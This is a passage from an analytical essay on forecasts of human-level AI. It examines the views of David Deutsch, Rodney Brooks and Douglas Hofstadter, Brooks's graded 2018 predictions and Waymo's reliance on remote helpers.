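Deutsch's statements from September 2025 are friendlier to LLMs than his theory might suggest. In the podcast he said that he writes perhaps twice as fast with their help and that they are going in "a great direction", though one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. Asked what a sign of AGI would look like, he replied that it would be a book or paper, not something in a machine, in which someone explains what general intelligence is and why a program with that property would have it. He saw no such sign and found this frustrating.

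Deutsch accepted a different sign of general intelligence in the same month. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a public conversation on September 24, 2025. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists have worked on this problem for about a century. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* quotes Altman's scenario, in which the model can also tell the story of how it found the answer and why it chose that problem, though its replies still look like ordinary output from a language model. Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence.

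Deutsch thinks the story behind a solution matters as much as the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his reason, which is that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He says human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, whereas a program just turns a prompt into output. Einstein had to decide that gravity was a problem worth years of work before he could solve it.

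The two signs, one a theory and the other a machine, are compatible if the theory would let people see AGI coming and the solved problem would let them recognize it afterward. Deutsch had written in 2019 that people will probably know an AGI when they see one, but that this won't help them to build it. He still concedes something by agreeing with Altman. If GPT-8 could pass the test, then a descendant of today's LLMs could be an AGI although nobody had published a theory of creativity. His claim that the theory must come first then becomes a prediction that models trained as they are now will never pass such a test, rather than a matter of logic, and events could prove it wrong.

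Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. This objection is fair under most definitions of AGI but weaker under Deutsch's, because he thinks the ability to create explanations is all or nothing. In his view, anything that has it can in principle explain whatever people can, limited only by speed and memory, so one clear case would be enough to show general intelligence. Someone who doubts that creativity is all or nothing will want more than one case.

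The story is harder to check than the physics. LLMs are trained on many scientists' accounts of how they came to a problem, so a model could write a convincing one that had nothing to do with what it did. People misremember their reasons too, but their friends and notebooks provide some evidence. For a model, investigators would need records of its work from before the discovery, showing that it took up the problem without being asked.

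Confirming the physics could also take a long time. Deutsch told Patel that current ideas about physical processes must break down at around 10⁻⁴² seconds, and that nobody knows what happens below that. No experiment comes near that scale. Physicists might judge a proposed theory by how well it explains what they already know, and might disagree about it for decades. The test could then identify an AGI only long after it had arrived.

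AI has since begun to work on the problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantizing gravity, which is not yet a solution. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. The systems therefore also fail the other half of the test, which requires the AI to have chosen the problem for its own reasons.

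## Brooks: laboratory success is far from working at scale

Rodney Brooks agrees with Deutsch that AGI is possible in principle and that nobody yet knows how to build it. He adds that people may not be smart enough to work it out. He has worked in AI since January 1976 and has sold robots to homes, factories and warehouses, and he argues from how long such machines took to become useful rather than from a theory of knowledge. He also puts dates on his predictions, which Deutsch won't do, so they can be proved wrong.

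### Seven ways to misjudge AI

Brooks (2017) describes seven errors that lead people to expect too much of AI too soon. He published the essay that September, and MIT Technology Review ran a version in October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

Four of the errors are fairly general. People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, a rule that Brooks takes from the futurist Roy Amara. They treat future AI as limitless magic, so no argument can count against it. They hear a "suitcase word" such as *learn*, which covers many abilities, and assume that a machine that learns in one sense learns in all of them. And they imagine Hollywood scenarios, in which a superintelligence appears in a world otherwise like today's. Brooks expects that people will by then have adapted to living with many weaker machines. That assumes people have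 enough time to adapt, which they might not in an intelligence explosion.

The most important error in forecasting human-level AI is inferring general competence from a single performance. If a stranger says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that a three-month-old can't play. That assumption is usually right about people, but an image-labeling program in 2017 could only produce the caption. It held no information about what people are or whether parks are outdoors.

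Brooks's example is out of date, since today's chatbots can answer all his questions about Frisbees, but people still make the mistake. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably plan a wedding, but we can't assume the same of an LLM. People can also make the mistake in reverse, which Brooks doesn't mention. A person who failed at simple arithmetic would be unlikely to solve a famous problem in mathematics, but anyone who judged LLMs that way in 2023 was badly wrong by 2026.

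Brooks misjudged one such gap himself. He argued in the essay that programs were a long way from improving AI on their own, because none could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was a fair description of programs in 2017, but nine years later OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

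Another error is to assume that whatever has been doubling will go on doubling. Brooks's example is the storage in a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone when he wrote the essay had 256, because customers had stopped asking for more once a device could hold all their music.

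Brooks gives three ways for an apparently exponential trend to fail. It can hit a physical limit, as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) was doing by 2017. Demand can disappear, as it did for the iPod. Or the process may never have been exponential. He puts AI progress in the last group, because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took thirty years to succeed and no known law predicts how often such successes come.

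METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every four months, are the obvious trend to test against this list. Demand is unlikely to fall, since an employer would pay far more for an AI that can work alone for a month than for one that can work alone for only an afternoon. Physical limits are a more serious worry, and Erdil's argument about chips and electricity is a version of it. As for the last possibility, nobody knows of a mechanism that guarantees the next doubling, but several years of fairly regular doublings don't look much like the isolated events Brooks described.

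Moore's law also shows that an exponential trend can last far longer than expected, a lesson Brooks doesn't draw. Gordon Moore had four data points in 1965 and extrapolated for only ten years. The trend lasted for fifty, although the doubling time grew from one year to more than two.

The last error on Brooks's list is to expect that a machine that works will soon be everywhere. Web companies can release new code every hour because another copy costs almost nothing, but hardware can stay in use for decades. Many cars bought in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040. New factories still use controllers programmed to imitate the electrical relays that such controllers began to replace in 1968. On the day Brooks wrote, even Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain these controllers.

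This point is only about adoption, since an AI could reach human level before anyone installed it. Brooks's warnings about competence and exponentials do bear on when human-level AI could exist, though they don't include a date.

### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks turned his point about deployment into a rough timetable. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people make wild predictions because they confuse processes that run at very different speeds.

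| Process | How long it takes | Brooks's example |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea leads to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model in 1943, deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, LLMs a decade later |
| Hype spreads | No set time, but fast | Ads for AI agents on San Francisco buses: none in mid-2025, on nearly every bus with AI ads a year later |
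| A finished product reaches mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, an operating system begun in 1969, and its free version Linux, begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| The technology reshapes the world economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

Once an idea works in the laboratory, a gold rush can follow, with major improvements about every six months. Outsiders who notice the field during this period may assume it always moves that fast.

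These durations depend heavily on the starting point. Brooks counts about sixty years of research behind LLMs, but only five and a half years passed between the first paper on the transformer, in June 2017, and the release of ChatGPT. Brooks might call the transformer a variation on an old idea, but then such variations can produce something as important as LLMs, and the next advance of that size may not need ten or twenty years of new research either.

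ChatGPT also counts against the claim that software takes 20 years to spread, since hundreds of millions of people were using it every week within three years. But Brooks mainly has in mind companies rebuilding themselves around a technology, which is different from people asking a chatbot for a recipe. A reader asked him under the post whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years. He replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had in all his examples. This is a sensible warning, but researchers can measure whether adoption has sped up, and Brooks offers no such evidence.

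Brooks has reported one exception, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he writes that he did not foresee growth on this scale, which is very fast for any complex technology.

Most of Brooks's timetable covers the period after a technology is first demonstrated. If a laboratory demonstrated human-level AI in 2030, his figures would put mass adoption around 2050 and a reshaped economy after 2100. These delays wouldn't make a forecast of 2030 wrong, and neither would the slow organizations that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Only the research stage affects when human-level AI arrives, and its length depends on whether the necessary ideas are still to come or are already several years old.

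### The predictions of January 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He used three kinds of date. "No earlier than 2030" means something won't happen before 2030, and may happen much later or never. "By 2030" means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date, giving a window.

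Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of each technology already existed. An electric car needed few new parts. The hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers through a tube at hundreds of miles per hour, needed almost everything, from door seals to a way of rescuing people from a stuck capsule. If nobody had shown something working even in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off. He thought a prototype was still a long way from general use, but that gradual improvements to something already used at scale might come fairly soon.

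Three of his entries come closest to human-level AI.

| What would exist | Date |
|---|---|
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people, as a six-year-old understands people | Not in my lifetime |

Brooks used "ongoing existence" to mean that no day is a repeat of another, whereas he said every day was a repeat for all AI systems at the time. He left a fuller explanation for a later post. On this scale, an LLM that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not yet have reached the level of a mouse. The scale makes sense for someone who has always wanted to build creatures that live in the world, but it is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do office work. A person could accept all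 three entries and still expect the purely cognitive AGI that Hassabis describes by 2030.

In the same post Brooks wrote that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability. He admitted that he had made the number up and that it might be too high by a factor of ten or more.

Brooks's best-known date for human-level AI, 2200, comes from *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers and entrepreneurs by the writer Martin Ford. Ford asked each interviewee for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. According to the chapter that Packt has put online, 18 gave a year, mostly on condition of anonymity, and five declined. Brooks's date was the latest and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, 2029, was the earliest, and both men gave theirs on the record. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial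 intelligence* (2018) also reports Brooks's date and quotes his one-word response, "Nonsense", to Kurzweil's.

Brooks did give the date 2200, and because of how Ford put the question, it is a median. He did not rule out human-level AI arriving sooner. If the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2200 would imply about a 27% chance by 2100 and about 11% by 2050. The 2050 figure is hard to reconcile with his prediction of "not in my lifetime" for AI with a six-year-old's understanding, so he presumably expected the chance to start near zero and rise later.

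Because the survey was small, Brooks's answer noticeably raised the average. The 18 dates averaged 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*, and would have averaged about 2093 without his.

### How the predictions have fared

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. He updated many of them in July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). The table lists a selection, with the status of each as he described it in one of the two reviews.

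| Prediction | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | LLMs, in 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 5 cities at the end of 2025, with 5 more planned for 2026 |
| Conversational agents with long-term context in general use | 2025 | Not yet; "too optimistic" |
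| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | No earlier than 2022, by 2026 | Will miss the later date |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's service looked like this by January 2025, with remote human help |

The entry on the next big thing is his most impressive success. He had also predicted that it would come from work already in print, and the transformer paper was six months old at the time. He admits he had no idea it would be LLMs. But the grade is generous, because he predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and LLMs are deep neural networks. Brooks himself describes them as the same kind of network with many more layers.

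Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is harder to grade. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have happened earlier than he predicted but aren't what companies had promised. He puts Waymo there because people help the cars remotely, and he still wants to claim that his prediction was accurate. Someone judging by the passenger's experience would say his predicted date was about eight years too late.

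In July Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction, so that services with remote helpers count. This hardly affects his chance of being right, because Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to prove him wrong. Relaxing the definition for the 2032 prediction would turn what he claims as a success into a clear miss. Both choices may be right, but he is grading his own predictions, and an independent judge might have chosen differently.

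"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right, because they fail only if something happens too soon. A forecaster who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have an excellent record for decades. Brooks correctly predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of sales before 2027. He now says he was far too optimistic, but the grade doesn't reflect that. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can work out his calibration.

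His "by" dates are riskier, and their record is mixed. LLMs arrived within the period he predicted, but weekly suborbital flights will not start by his date. He predicted that a second US company would put people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing did not do so until June 2024. Brooks says his 2031 date for the first large city area reserved for driverless cars is in grave danger.

He still did much better than the people he was arguing with. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them should have come true by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had. He has also left his original dates in public view and reported his misses, which few forecasters of AI have done for as long. (The tables do differ in one place, where the first restricted taxi service moved from 2022 to 2021. Brooks (2019) mentions fixing a typo in an entry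 about self-driving taxis, which may explain it.)

Brooks's scorecard is a limited guide to human-level AI, mainly because none of the 2018 entries is about programming, mathematics or scientific research, where AI has since advanced fastest. His record is good evidence of his judgment about robots and how quickly people adopt new technology, but it can't show how well he would have forecast the abilities that most of today's early forecasts of human-level AI rely on.

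### Waymo and its human helpers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google, is the best test of Brooks's views on deployment. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025. He argues that special cases take decades to find and fix unless a company carefully restricts where and how it uses an AI system. In his laws of AI, he adds that the fixes are "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

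Brooks saw such a case outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped on the steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze by. Brooks walked toward the car to make it back up. A human driver would have seen the problem and turned around. The Waymo eventually turned around too, and Brooks infers that it had requested help and that someone had told it which way to face.

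Brooks counts three groups of people who keep the service running. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff send the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 each time they go out to fix a small problem, such as a door a passenger left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need remote help, but Brooks reports a belief that robotaxis send requests for it every few miles.

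Even at that rate, the cars would do nearly all of the driving. Suppose a car averages 15 miles per hour and needs 30 seconds of a helper's time every five miles. It then needs help once every 20 minutes, so one helper could in principle look after 40 cars. The arrangement breaks down when all the cars request help at once, because the last one waits about 20 minutes. Something like this happened on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many of them requested confirmation from a person that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could choose what to do without human help.

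Waymo's service has grown anyway. Brooks wrote in August 2026 that it had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he called tiny next to the number of cars in the city. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that by November the service was giving more than half a million rides a week. It also cites Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In 2017 Brooks thought real deployment might take four to six decades from the first freeway demonstration in 1987, which would put it between 2027 and 2047. Waymo's deployment came at the early end of that range or slightly before it.

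Freeways have been harder. Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from them in May 2026 after several safety incidents. It had to withdraw them again in November, when California barred them because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Even bad drivers rarely make these mistakes. Such situations are the kind of special case Brooks warned about, and the cars mishandled them after many millions of miles of practice.

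Occasional hints from a remote human hardly matter to a passenger, or to a taxi driver worried about work. They matter to Waymo because they cost money, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis are profitable. He is also right to stress the human help when the question is human-level AI, because the survey definition of HLMI requires *unaided* machines. The injury figures come from cars and helpers working together, so they don't show what the cars could do alone.

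### Language models in boxes, and robot hands

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the years up to January 2036. His prediction about LLMs is that useful and safe versions will need to explain which data led to which outputs, and that developers will surround them with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in". He distrusts LLMs on their own because they learn which words are likely to come next, and so produce something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. When he first used ChatGPT, for a programming job, its detailed instructions relied on functions that didn't exist.

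The second half of this prediction looks sound. Brooks points to coding assistants, where he sees real progress in what he calls a narrow field. Mathematics may be a better example, since Lean lets a mathematician trust a proof without trusting the LLM that helped write it. But a box like this doesn't necessarily limit an LLM to small achievements, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. The first half has less support so far. Brooks mentions that Google's Gemini now cites its sources, but a link that supports an answer doesn't show which training data produced it.

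He has been firmer about jobs. In January 2025, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks denied that AI was about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. As of December 2026, companies still employ many programmers and scientists. This is only weak evidence against an early date for human-level AI, because AI could do most of the programming long before companies stopped employing programmers.

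His prediction about robots does concern capability. He expects the dexterity of robots in practical use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe for people to stand near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism. In 2018 he had hoped dexterous hands would be generally available by 2040, but expected them no earlier than 2030.

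Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. Many hope robots will pick up dexterity by watching people, but a video shows where the fingers go, not how hard they press. People can grasp things they can't see, or hold several small objects in one hand while moving one of them. Brooks says current training ignores forces and inertia, or tries to cancel them out, and so treats a robot like a character in a video game. He also argues, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

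Balance causes a separate problem. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors. Cutting the power to a humanoid may make it fall on the person the button was meant to protect. Lighter robots are safer, but they can't hold up an elderly person who needs help getting out of bed. Brooks predicted that robots able to give the elderly several kinds of physical help would not arrive before 2028. By July 2026 he had not seen a reliable demonstration of even one kind.

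He expects machines built for particular jobs to do better. Suction grippers have improved greatly since 2018, partly because a soft cup bends to fit whatever it picks up, leaving the software much less to control. The French towel-folding robot fits this expectation well.

Figure's humanoid is a harder case for Brooks. In July he dismissed home demonstrations as theater, filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He speaks with some authority, since iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. But Figure used real homes that were new to its robot, which answers part of his complaint. At the reported success rate of 56%, a household that used the robot daily could expect it to fail about three days a week. Its chores also didn't include climbing steps, a requirement in his prediction about home robots. He predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than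 2026 and an expensive product no earlier than 2030, so even a complete success this year would not have contradicted him.

OpenAI's Astra can teach itself to paint with a robotic arm, which hints that general models may pick up physical skills without special training. But painting requires little of the gripping and bracing that Brooks has in mind, so it doesn't yet test his argument about touch. Brooks also gives no measure for "pathetic" dexterity and allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still deserve the word, so he and his critics could disagree in 2036 about who was right.

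If Brooks is right about robot hands, HLMI is very unlikely before 2036 however good LLMs become, because too many tasks need hands. Forecasters whose definition excludes physical work could accept everything he says about robots without changing their dates.

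## Hofstadter: why a critic of early dates changed his mind

Unlike Deutsch and Brooks, Douglas Hofstadter no longer holds the views that made him a skeptic. For most of his career he thought machines would need centuries to approach the human mind. In 2023 he said they might eclipse people in five years, or perhaps twenty, and that he had no way of knowing. His old reasons deserve as much attention as his new dates, because machines later did several things he had thought would require a mind like ours.

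### Fluid analogy and the strange loop

Like Deutsch and Brooks, Hofstadter never doubted that a machine could think in principle. He doubted it would happen soon because of the computers he grew up with. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), a podcast interview transcript, he recalls that around 1960 a single typing error could ruin a program, and that a program that ran did what the programmer had typed, even if the programmer had meant something else. He saw AI as the attempt to make rigid machines behave fluidly, and he expected that to take hundreds of years.

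He used "fluidity" mainly to mean the ability to see that two different situations are alike in the way that matters. Suppose a friend admits to not having read your article, and you reply that you never wanted them to. A listener immediately thinks of the fable of the fox and the sour grapes. The listener has ignored almost every detail of the conversation and noticed that you, like the fox, claim not to have wanted what you didn't get. In Hofstadter's view, most human thinking consists of analogies like this.

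His research group studied the ability on a small scale, using letter puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *iijjkk* change to? A program that applies the change literally moves only the last letter on by one and answers *iijjkl*. Most people prefer *iijjll*, because they see three pairs and treat the last pair as one thing. No letter follows *z*, so a solver given *xyz* has to reconsider what the original change was. A rule that suits one puzzle can give a silly answer to the next, so a programmer can't write down the right rule in advance.

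Hofstadter also thought that a mind needs a self. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he explained the self as a "strange loop". According to the definition Norton quotes in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, a strange loop occurs when we move up or down through the levels of a hierarchy and find ourselves back where we started. For example, one of Bach's pieces rises through a series of keys and returns to the key it began in. The logician Kurt Gödel also produced such a loop when he made numbers stand for statements about numbers and used this to build a statement of arithmetic about itself.

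In Hofstadter's account, a brain does something similar. It contains symbols for the things around it and one for the person whose brain it is. That symbol develops as the person acts and sees what happens, and it affects what the person does next. Hofstadter believes that this symbol is what an "I" is. Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review of his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, compares this self-reference to two mirrors facing each other, although the mirrors contain only pictures of themselves, while the brain's symbol refers to the person.

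The programs of the 1970s could not make flexible analogies or model themselves, so human-level AI looked very far away. But this argument supports a late date only if a machine needs both abilities to match people and programmers have to work out how to program them.

### A wrong guess about chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asked ten questions about the future of AI and guessed at the answers. One was whether any chess program would be able to beat everyone. He guessed not. Some programs might be able to, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs, and one of them might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deutsch's AGI is similar in that it could also refuse to play.

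Melanie Mitchell, a complexity scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, explains his reasoning in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). In the mid-1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded Hofstadter that experts choose moves mainly by recognizing the kind of position, and search ahead much less than programs do. If top-level play requires that kind of perception, a champion program must be able to perceive and use abstract concepts, and so would be good at much more than chess.

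In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, but it couldn't talk about poetry. Hearst may have been right about how people play, but Hofstadter had assumed that a machine would have to play the same way. Brooks warns against inferring general competence from a single performance, and Hofstadter had made that inference about chess eighteen years before Deep Blue's win.

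After such a failure, a critic can decide either that the machine thinks or that the task never required thought. Hofstadter decided that chess hadn't required general intelligence. A reader of Marcus's newsletter praises Hofstadter for basing this conclusion on how the programs worked. The conclusion was clearly correct for Deep Blue, but a critic who responds to every success this way will never have to change his mind about machines.

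Music was harder for him to explain away. A program called EMI composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin, which deeply troubled Hofstadter when he played it on his piano. He later had a pianist play an EMI mazurka and a little-known Chopin mazurka at the Eastman School of Music, where many of the faculty thought the program's piece was the real Chopin. According to Mitchell, Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess and that their work terrified him.

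In public he had sounded calmer. In May 2006 he spoke at the Singularity Summit at Stanford, a meeting about the possibility that machines will far surpass people and transform the world. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement circulated by another speaker, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), lists his topic as how likely a network of "superminds" was to eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. A blogger's summary of the talk, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, describes him as skeptical of the short timescales but concerned that mainstream scientists were neither taking the idea seriously nor finding serious arguments against it. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), by a member of the audience, calls him one of the less hostile skeptics and says his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

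### Translation and trick questions

In a 2018 article in The Atlantic, Hofstadter set out to show how little neural networks understood of the text they translated. One of his test passages described a couple who own two of everything, such as his car and her car. In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so both phrases become *sa voiture*. A human translator adds a few words to make clear whose car is whose. Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which doesn't show that the cars have different owners. Hofstadter concluded that the program was processing words without any idea of the couple they described.

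The test exposed a real but temporary failing of neural networks. Four years later, in an essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), he was amazed by the recent achievements he listed, including their translation of complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second.

Most of that essay is about a different test. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, put absurd questions to GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI had released two years earlier. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered October 13, 2017. When they asked why President Obama didn't have a prime number of friends, it answered that he was not a prime number. Hofstadter called the answers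 "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought most people missed this because they asked only easy questions, which GPT-3 could answer from the text it was trained on.

Other users soon replied that they got better answers with a different prompt. When they told GPT-3 beforehand that some questions might be nonsense and that it should say so, it rejected many of the absurd ones. This makes sense because GPT-3 continued text in a plausible way, and in most written lists of questions and answers, each question gets a straight answer.

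The reply weakens Hofstadter's conclusion that there were no concepts at all behind GPT-3's answers. A warning that some questions are nonsense doesn't reveal which ones, and a system can't sort them without some grasp of what the words refer to. Hofstadter had measured what GPT-3 did by default and treated it as the most it could do. Still, GPT-3 fell short of a person, who needs no warning to notice that nobody walks across the Channel.

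Hofstadter wrote that a network that could also see, hear and act might eventually form flexible concepts, but that to be conscious it would still have to know itself as well as people know themselves. He thought this self-knowledge, which he called a strange loop, was "at least decades away", but he asked readers not to hold him to that because his record of prediction wasn't impressive and the world was changing faster than he had expected.

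### Core beliefs collapse

The podcast interview appeared in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hofstadter said that some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing. AI systems had beaten Kasparov, then some of the best Go players, and had then learned to translate, answer difficult questions in ordinary language and write poetry. He admitted that they still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. But he thought they might very soon be far more intelligent, and said he thought about this every day and hated it. When people asked him how soon, part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

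Hofstadter probably changed his mind because of AI's accumulated successes rather than any single one. Deep Blue had a shortcut for chess and EMI had one for music, and neither could do the other's work. A single LLM can discuss nearly every subject, which makes it much harder to believe that there is a separate shortcut for each. Hofstadter could also no longer safely use analogy to distinguish human thought from AI. In July 2023 he told a New York Times columnist that AI had not been able to recognize things like sour grapes reliably two years earlier, but was now doing so all the time.

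He would also never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a feed-forward network like an LLM, in which signals travel only from input to output. Several commenters under the transcript objected that LLMs do contain a kind of loop. An LLM produces a word or part of a word, adds it to the text so far, and runs the whole text through the network again. A 500-word answer therefore takes at least 500 passes, and each pass can build on the words produced by earlier ones. One commenter compared this to writing down your thoughts and rereading them. The commenters disagreed about how much information the loop can carry, but if they were right that it matters, LLMs challenge Hofstadter's old ideas about thought less than he supposed.

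His essay in The Atlantic that July has a very different tone. Norton quotes him as calling LLMs "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they fill the world with fakery. He accused them of glibly rehashing words and phrases from their training, and said it made no sense to let a chatbot replace the slower, authentic voice of a living human.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In the essay, Hofstadter mainly objects to letting a machine speak for a person, a view someone can hold however capable the machine is. In the interview, he was describing where the technology was heading. Still, a reader who knew only the essay would have thought he was still a skeptic and badly misjudged his timeline.

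His estimates had been shrinking for thirty years by then. Hofstadter told the science writer John Horgan, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), that he wrote an essay around 1993 titled "Who will be we, in 2493?". It was about whether the machines that succeed us would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to change it to 2033. The implied wait fell from 500 years to about 100 and then to eight. A title isn't a forecast, and he said in the same interview that he couldn't give a time frame, but the changes show that he came to expect such machines much sooner.

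### The 2026 paper

Hofstadter published his most considered statement, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in May 2026. Norton quotes from it at length. Hofstadter argues that when words act like things in the world, they refer to those things and mean them, which he shortens to "Meaning is as meaning does." He says that thinking is then going on behind the words, and that where there is thinking there is consciousness and a real "I".

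Hofstadter's evidence is mixed. He asked a model how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. The answer was sensible, and he was stunned by how well its words fitted the way real objects behave, but it was followed by the nonsensical claim that the upright nail's sharp tip would stop the nail from rolling off. Mitchell gave another model a similar puzzle with a marshmallow, a toothpick, some pudding and a full glass of water, and its answer was to stand the glass on the marshmallow. Hofstadter writes that such blunders revive his doubts that LLMs have concepts at all, and that this doubt is "a huge relief". He concludes that the words of today's systems do have meaning, but only to a limited degree.

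He also admits, with dismay, that LLMs already do something like passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people can't tell it from a human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) supports him with experiments in which interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time, then tried to pick out the person. With suitable prompts, three AI systems were mistaken for the person at least half the time, so the interrogators did no better than chance. The conversations were short, and Jones and Bergen question how well the test measures intelligence.

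Hofstadter notes that present systems have no lifetime of experience, no memory of particular events and not much of a model of themselves, but he expects this to change. He writes that when a future AI's use of the word "I" rings true to us, it will be the sign of a real "I" inside the machine. He fearfully suspects that this will happen fairly soon, "perhaps even by 2033".

This estimate is the best one to compare with his earlier ones, because in 2022 he also estimated when a machine with a self would arrive. He said then that it was at least decades away, and in 2026 that it was perhaps seven years away. Some of the difference may come from an easier standard, since in 2026 he required the machine to sound right rather than to know itself as well as a person does.

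People are also poor judges of whether an LLM's "I" rings true, as Hofstadter knows. In a 2025 letter that Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter replied to a reader who believed that LLMs had become conscious. Dozens of people had sent him similar messages, full of excited talk about recursion, and he found the LLMs' words in them to be empty banter that owed a lot to science fiction. He blamed the Eliza effect, the tendency to see a mind behind a program's words. An LLM's "I" therefore already rings true to dozens of his readers but not to him, and the 2026 test doesn't settle whose judgment should count.

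A forecaster can leave open whether a machine has a self, because the usual definitions of human-level AI concern only what machines can do. Hofstadter's 2033 is a guess about when a machine will have a self, although he plainly expects the abilities to come with it.

### Ability without built-in self-reference

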